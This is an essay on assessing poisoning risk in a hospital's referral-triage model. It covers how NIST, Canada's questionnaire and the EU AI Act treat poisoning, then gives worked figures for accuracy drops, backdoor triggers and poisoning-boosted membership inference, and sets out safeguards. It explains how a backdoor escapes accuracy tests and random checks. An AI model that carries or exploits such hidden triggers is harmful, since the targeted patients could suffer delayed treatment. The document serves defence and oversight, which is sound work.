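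The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, covers both questions. It includes harm to people and names data poisoning as a common security concern. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues take their concept of security from the framework. They define risk as a combination of how far an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. They do not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the use, so a hospital has to set its own limit.

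The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire before they automate a decision about a member of the public. A senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, is responsible for it. The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, then reviews its answers on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

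The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The percentage of risk points determines which of four impact levels applies, and higher levels bring stricter requirements. A department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points lowers its risk score by 15%. For example, a score of 90 (53%, Level III) would fall to 76.5 (45%, Level II).

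The description does not mention poisoning. The nearest item is the "risk of system exploitation", one of several indicators in a group of ten questions that together carry 22 points, or 13% of the total, so even the most worrying answer would change a department's score little. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This rule is cautious for questions about safeguards, because an unknown safeguard earns little or no credit, but lenient for questions about risk, because a department that has never looked for a danger can score lower than one that has found it.

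The EU's AI Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 9* page sets out the provider's duty to manage the risks of a high-risk system throughout its life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them to an acceptable level, and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance.

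Article 9 doesn't name poisoning, but it covers foreseeable misuse. *Article 3* of the Act describes this as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". Poisoning fits this description badly because it changes a system instead of using it, although sending a trigger to the finished model is a kind of use. According to aai-institute's *Risk Management System*, an engineering guide to the Act, the provider must also assess use by a malicious actor. Whether poisoning counts as misuse may matter little in practice, because Article 9 also covers foreseeable risks when people use the system as intended, such as when a doctor relies on a poisoned model in good faith.

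*Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data (data poisoning) or on pre-trained components (model poisoning). It doesn't cover how many people a successful attack would hurt or set a minimum level of protection. A draft European cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, covers both kinds of poisoning, according to the summary of *Artificial intelligence - Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*. Providers that follow an officially published standard are presumed to comply with the law. By October 2026, however, the only such standard covered quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. In the meantime, providers can use national advice, such as Spanish AI regulator AESIA's cybersecurity guideline, which has separate chapters on data security and attacks on models.

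Some deployers have to make their own assessment under *Article 27*. They include public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. They must describe:

- how they will use the system;
- how long and how often they will use it;
- which groups of people it is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those groups;
- how people will oversee it;
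- what they will do if the harm occurs, including how they will handle complaints.

No item on this list covers how an attacker could alter the model. The deployer must take account of the information the provider supplies, which under *Article 13* includes the levels of accuracy and cybersecurity the provider has tested. Information about poisoning therefore reaches the deployer's assessment mainly through the provider's documents. If those documents contain little about it, the deployer can complete every item and still leave poisoning out.

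The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a questionnaire for these deployers until 15 January 2027. The duty begins on 2 December 2027. The template follows the structure of Article 27, so deployers will have to raise tampering themselves unless the final version adds a question about it.

| Framework | Who makes the assessment | Harm to people | Tampering with the model |
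|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any developer, provider or user that adopts it | Covered in detail | No heading for it, but fits under system failures |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation that adopts it | Covered | Names data poisoning |
| Canada's questionnaire | Federal departments | Covered in detail | Only a general item on exploitation |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Provider | Covered | Not named, but arguably a foreseeable risk |
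| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Provider | Not covered | Names data and model poisoning |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | Covered in detail | Not covered |

Even in the EU, a hospital may have no legal duty to make an assessment of this kind. Article 27 can apply to private hospitals as well as public ones, because *Recital 96*, part of the Act's introduction, includes healthcare among the public services that private bodies may provide. But the article covers only systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as sorting emergency patients, so it excludes a model that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The hospital could still make an assessment voluntarily, and the rest of the work would be much the same.

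### A hospital that sorts referrals

Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort 200,000 referral letters a year into urgent and routine, and the model sorts 92% of them correctly when it has not been poisoned. The figures are invented, but the example illustrates why the assessor should make a separate entry for each effect of poisoning.

The first entry is an accuracy drop of 1.5 percentage points, which causes 200,000 × 0.015 = 3,000 extra errors a year on top of the 16,000 that the clean model would make. If a third of the extra errors send urgent patients to the routine queue, staff notice half of those in time, and one in 100 of the remaining delays causes an injury, the accuracy drop injures about five more patients each year.

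The hospital would find this drop only if it tested enough letters. With separate samples of 2,000 letters before and after the poisoning, the two scores would have to differ by about 1.7 points before the hospital could rule out chance. With 10,000 letters in each sample, 0.8 points would be enough. If all 3,000 errors affected a group that accounts for 5% of referrals, accuracy for that group would fall by 30 points.

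The second entry is a backdoor with an attack success rate of 95%. If 20 letters a year contain the trigger, the model missorts 19 of them. That lowers overall accuracy by 19 ÷ 200,000, or 0.0095 percentage points, which no accuracy test would detect. A random check of 2,000 of the year's letters would have only an 18% chance of including at least one with the trigger. A clean model might have missorted one or two of the 20 anyway, so the poisoning adds slightly fewer than 19 errors.

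These 19 errors could still do as much harm as the other 3,000. An attacker who chooses the patients can pick those for whom a delay is most dangerous, and may be able to word the letters so that staff notice nothing. If a third of the 19 delays caused an injury, about six patients would be hurt. If the attacker instead sold places in the urgent queue, the patients directly harmed would be those who had to wait longer, and they would be hard to identify. The assessor should therefore record who might use the trigger and why, as well as how often it works.

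The third entry concerns privacy. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether ten particular patients were in the training data, and all ten were. In *Truth Serum*, poisoning raised the success rate of membership inference from 7% to 59%. At those rates, the attacker would identify 5.9 of the ten patients on average, instead of 0.7. This is only an illustration, since the rates come from CIFAR-10 photographs and nobody measured them on referral letters. The attack requires a close copy of each patient's record and access to the model's confidence in its answers. Membership reveals little if the hospital trained the model on all its patients, but a great deal if it used only referrals to a psychiatric clinic.

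| Effect | Assumption | Result | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | 1.5 points on 200,000 referrals | 3,000 extra errors a year | −1.5 points |
| Backdoor | 95% success on 20 triggered referrals | 19 errors a year | Normally none, because ordinary test letters lack the trigger |
| Membership inference | 59% success instead of 7% on 10 patients | 5.9 patients identified instead of 0.7 | Too small to detect if the attacker adds only a few records |

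Adding up the final results would make no sense, because a delayed operation and a loss of privacy are different harms to different people. The three effects also require different safeguards. A large test set helps with the accuracy drop, checks on the origin of the weights and data help with the backdoor, and limits on who can query the model help with membership inference.

### Deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost

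All three entries describe what happens if someone poisons the model, but nobody knows how likely poisoning is. The hospital can't get that probability from the public databases of attacks and harms, but it can calculate how likely poisoning would have to be for a safeguard to pay for itself.

Let L be the loss if poisoning occurs, e the share of the risk that the safeguard removes, and c its yearly cost. If the yearly probability of poisoning is p, the safeguard prevents an average loss of p × e × L a year. It breaks even when this equals its cost:

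break-even probability = c ÷ (e × L)

Suppose a successful attack would cost the hospital €2,000,000, including rechecking old referrals, compensating patients and replacing the model. A yearly programme of tests and supplier checks costs €50,000 and halves the risk. The break-even probability is 50,000 ÷ (0.5 × 2,000,000) = 0.05, or 5% a year. If the hospital thinks the probability is higher, it should buy the safeguard. Over a five-year contract, a yearly risk of 5% amounts to a 23% chance of at least one attack, which managers may find easier to judge.

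The answer depends heavily on the other two estimates. The next table shows the break-even probability for the same €50,000 programme under different assumptions.

| Share of the risk removed | Loss of €500,000 | Loss of €2,000,000 | Loss of €10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 3.1% | 0.6% |

A safeguard can reduce the risk by making an attack less likely or by limiting the damage. In the example, the accuracy drop causes 250 extra errors a month. If the hospital took nine months to notice, which is within the 6 to 12 months that Abtahi and colleagues estimate for health care, there would be 2,250 extra errors. A monthly test that found the problem after one month would limit this to 250. The same test could find ordinary problems, such as a change in how doctors write their letters. If that saved the hospital €30,000 a year,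 the test's net cost would be €20,000 and the break-even probability would fall to 2%.

The calculation includes only what the hospital would pay. A patient whose cancer goes untreated for months suffers a loss that compensation may not cover, and the hospital might never trace the delay to the model, in which case it would pay nothing. A safeguard that is not justified financially may still be worth buying to protect patients. If a loss of €2,000,000 would bankrupt a small hospital, it also has reason to spend more than the amount the formula gives.

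Some assessors would object to this exercise because invented probabilities give false precision. A committee that reads "5%" may forget that the €2,000,000 behind it was a guess. An alternative is the method in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), which advises EU-funded researchers on how to assess the effects of AI on people's rights. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numeric scores or averaging across rights. The advice is for research projects and is not official EU guidance, but a hospital could use the same approach.

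The objection is valid for any assessment that invents a probability and multiplies it by a loss to get an "expected cost of poisoning". A break-even calculation instead finds how often poisoning would have to occur to justify a safeguard. It still relies on guesses about the loss and the safeguard's effect, and the table shows how much those matter, so the hospital should report a range of break-even frequencies. Whatever their exact estimate, most people would reject a safeguard that is justified only if poisoning occurs more than once every two years, and most would accept one that is justified even if it occurs once in 160 years. Between those extremes, the committee can use the calculation to identify what it disagrees about.

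Verbal levels have a similar weakness. One committee member may use "low" for a yearly probability of 1% and another for 10%. The break-even point in the main example lies between these figures, so the two could agree on the label and need opposite decisions. Levels work better for comparing harms that have no common unit, such as an injury and a loss of privacy, and Mantelero's refusal to average is sensible for this purpose. The hospital can use levels to describe the harm to each right and ranges of numbers to decide what to spend.

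Other quantities, including clean accuracy, attack success rate and the number of referrals, are measured by counting and should stay numerical. Shapira and colleagues estimate an attack's success rate from published experiments. This is useful when no one has tested the hospital's own model, but the assessor should label the figure as coming from published experiments. The 59% in the example needs the same label. A CVSS score ranks severity, so it should not be used as a probability in the formula.

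### What to ask the supplier

The loss estimate depends mostly on facts that the hospital has or can collect. The chance of an attack and the value of the safeguards depend more on how the supplier built and protected the model. A sentence such as "we found no evidence of poisoning" is worth little without details of who looked and how. The hospital should ask for:

- the origin of the model and its data, including any base model that the supplier downloaded and any dataset that outsiders could edit;
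- a digital fingerprint of the weights that the supplier tested;
- a list of who could change the data, training code and weights, and records of the changes they made;
- clean accuracy on letters from hospitals that supplied no training data, with the number of letters and separate results for each group of patients;
- the methods the supplier used to look for backdoors, how many known backdoors those methods found in trials, and whether the trials included attackers who knew about the methods;
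- the success rate of membership inference at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, both on the model as sold and on a copy that the supplier poisoned for the test;
- the value of ε and the definition of one record, if the supplier claims differential privacy;
- a contractual promise to report intrusions, withdrawn datasets and suspected poisoning within a fixed number of days, and to keep earlier versions of the model and its data.

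The fifth item needs particular care because finding no backdoors could mean either that the model is clean or that the search method does not work. To test the method, a supplier can plant harmless backdoors in spare copies of the model and ask a separate team to find them. Finding 18 of 20 planted backdoors is better evidence than finding none in the real model, but it only shows how well the method detects backdoors like those the supplier thought of planting.

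Article 13 will entitle deployers of high-risk systems to some of this information. The provider must state in its instructions the levels of accuracy and cybersecurity it has tested, and any known circumstance that could affect them. It must also cover performance for particular groups and details of the training data, but only "when appropriate". The article does not mention fingerprints, attack success rates or records of who changed the weights, so the hospital would have to negotiate for these in the contract, and it will have more influence before it signs.

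Another objection is that deployers cannot inspect the models they buy. Many suppliers offer a model only as an online service and treat its weights and training data as trade secrets. Microsoft's scanner, one of the better tools for finding backdoors, needs the model's files. The Government of Canada tells departments to consult their lawyers about licences that limit how they can access and test proprietary systems. The supplier may also be unable to answer questions about poisoning if it built its product on another company's model. Vassilev and colleagues class model poisoning as a supply-chain attack, in which the problem can begin several companies before the supplier.

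The objection is weak for accuracy, because the hospital can send its own letters to an online service and count the errors without access to the weights. It can also find accuracy losses in particular groups if it has enough correctly labelled letters from each.

The objection is largely correct for backdoors, because a buyer who cannot examine the weights has few ways to look for a trigger. The hospital can still limit what a backdoor could do. It could let the model move patients up the queue but require a nurse to approve every decision to leave a patient in the routine queue, although with 200,000 letters a year that might use up most of the time saved. A rule that would take less of the nurses' time is to send them a letter only when the model and a simple keyword list give different results. Poisoning the model would not affect the list, so an attacker would have to find a way past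 both.

Membership inference falls between the two. A hospital that controls who can query the model can make the attack harder by withholding the model's confidence scores and limiting the number of queries. If the supplier offers the same model to other customers, the attacker could become one of them. Only the supplier can then limit the attacker's queries, and the hospital has to rely on the supplier's promise to do so.

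A single hospital may also be too small a customer to get answers. Several hospitals that buy the same model could share the cost of an independent inspector who is bound to keep the weights secret. If the supplier refuses that too, the assessor should write "unknown" for the risk of a backdoor. Writing "low" would repeat the flaw in Canada's scoring rule, which gives the lowest score to a question nobody can answer. The hospital can then decide whether to accept an unknown risk for this use. It might do so for a model that drafts appointment reminders but not for one that decides who sees a doctor first.

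### Repeating the measurements after an update

Evidence about a model applies only to the version the supplier tested. New weights could contain poison that the old ones did not, even if the update was only meant to improve spelling. The hospital should treat each update as a new model until it has repeated the main measurements.

The first check is whether the fingerprint of the installed weights matches the one the supplier published. A match shows that nobody altered the file after the supplier made the fingerprint, but not that the supplier's own copy is clean. With an online service, the hospital can't run this check itself, so its contract should at least require notice of every change. Otherwise the hospital may not know that the model has been updated.

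The hospital should then run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 labelled letters. If one version is right and the other wrong on 400 of them, a difference of about 0.4 percentage points or more is unlikely to be due to chance, so a drop of 1.5 points would be clear. Results for each group of patients will be less precise. If the hospital has 500 letters from a group and treats the two versions' scores as independent, it could detect a drop of about 3.4 points. It should not give the test letters to the supplier, because a model trained on them would score well whatever its faults.

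Clinicians should also read the letters that the new version moved from urgent to routine. There may be only a few hundred of them, and a shared phrase, clinic or diagnosis would be a reason to investigate. A stored set of old letters is unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger, so the hospital should also check a sample of current letters. As with the dismissed security alerts in Karlsen and Eilertsen's scenario, the sample should include some letters marked routine from every clinic instead of being entirely random.

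Two measurements may require the supplier's help. If the weights have changed, the supplier should repeat its search for backdoors. If the new version was trained on patient records, the supplier should also repeat the membership inference test, since the new version may expose records that the previous one did not.

Comparing two versions of a model shows only what changed between them. If the old version contained a backdoor, the new one may have kept it, and the comparison would not reveal it. The hospital should also compare the model's output with something the supplier did not build, such as experienced nurses' decisions on a few hundred letters.

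It should set the limits for all these tests before seeing the results, as Article 9 requires of providers. For example, it might reject any update that loses more than 1 point overall or 5 points in any group. Without such a limit, managers who want the update's new features may accept a loss that they would have rejected in advance.

### When to reopen the assessment

Most of the existing rules for updating an assessment depend on changes that the organisation knows about. Under Article 27, a deployer must update its information when it considers that an item has changed or is out of date. ISO/IEC 42005's final draft also recommends completing the new assessment before making the change that prompted it. This works for a planned update, but an attacker gives no notice. The hospital therefore needs to add events that suggest tampering:

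- the fingerprint of the weights does not match the supplier's, or the model's behaviour changes without an announced update;
- accuracy falls below the limit set in advance, either overall or for one group of patients;
- several errors share an unusual phrase, a sender or a diagnosis;
- the supplier reports an intrusion, changes its base model or withdraws a dataset;
- someone breaks into a computer that holds the weights, the training data or the training code;
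- researchers publish an attack that works on the same base model, or a scanner that could find backdoors the earlier search would have missed.

Changes in how the hospital uses the model can also increase the harm from poisoning, even if the model stays the same. If nurses stop checking routine decisions, a backdoor they would have caught can delay treatment. If the hospital lets the model book appointments or send emails, the same backdoor can do more harm. Doubling the number of referrals would double the errors from a given accuracy drop. Each of these changes raises L in the break-even formula, so a safeguard that was too expensive last year may now be worth its cost.

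The hospital should decide in advance what to do while it investigates. If it finds a sign as serious as a mismatched fingerprint, it could go back to sorting letters by hand or to an earlier version of the model whose fingerprint it has checked. Sorting by hand would require enough trained staff at short notice. A nurse who takes two minutes per letter would need more than 18 hours to sort a day's post of about 550 letters, so the work would occupy at least two or three nurses full-time. The hospital should also keep the suspect weights, logs and letters, because investigators will need them to find the cause. If a patient has been seriously harmed, the rules on incident reporting may restrict changes to the system.

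Even if the investigation finds an ordinary explanation, such as a new letter template at one clinic, the assessor should record what happened, what the investigators ruled out and which questions remain open. If the same clinic's letters cause problems again six months later, the next assessor can see whether anyone has already checked them for a trigger.
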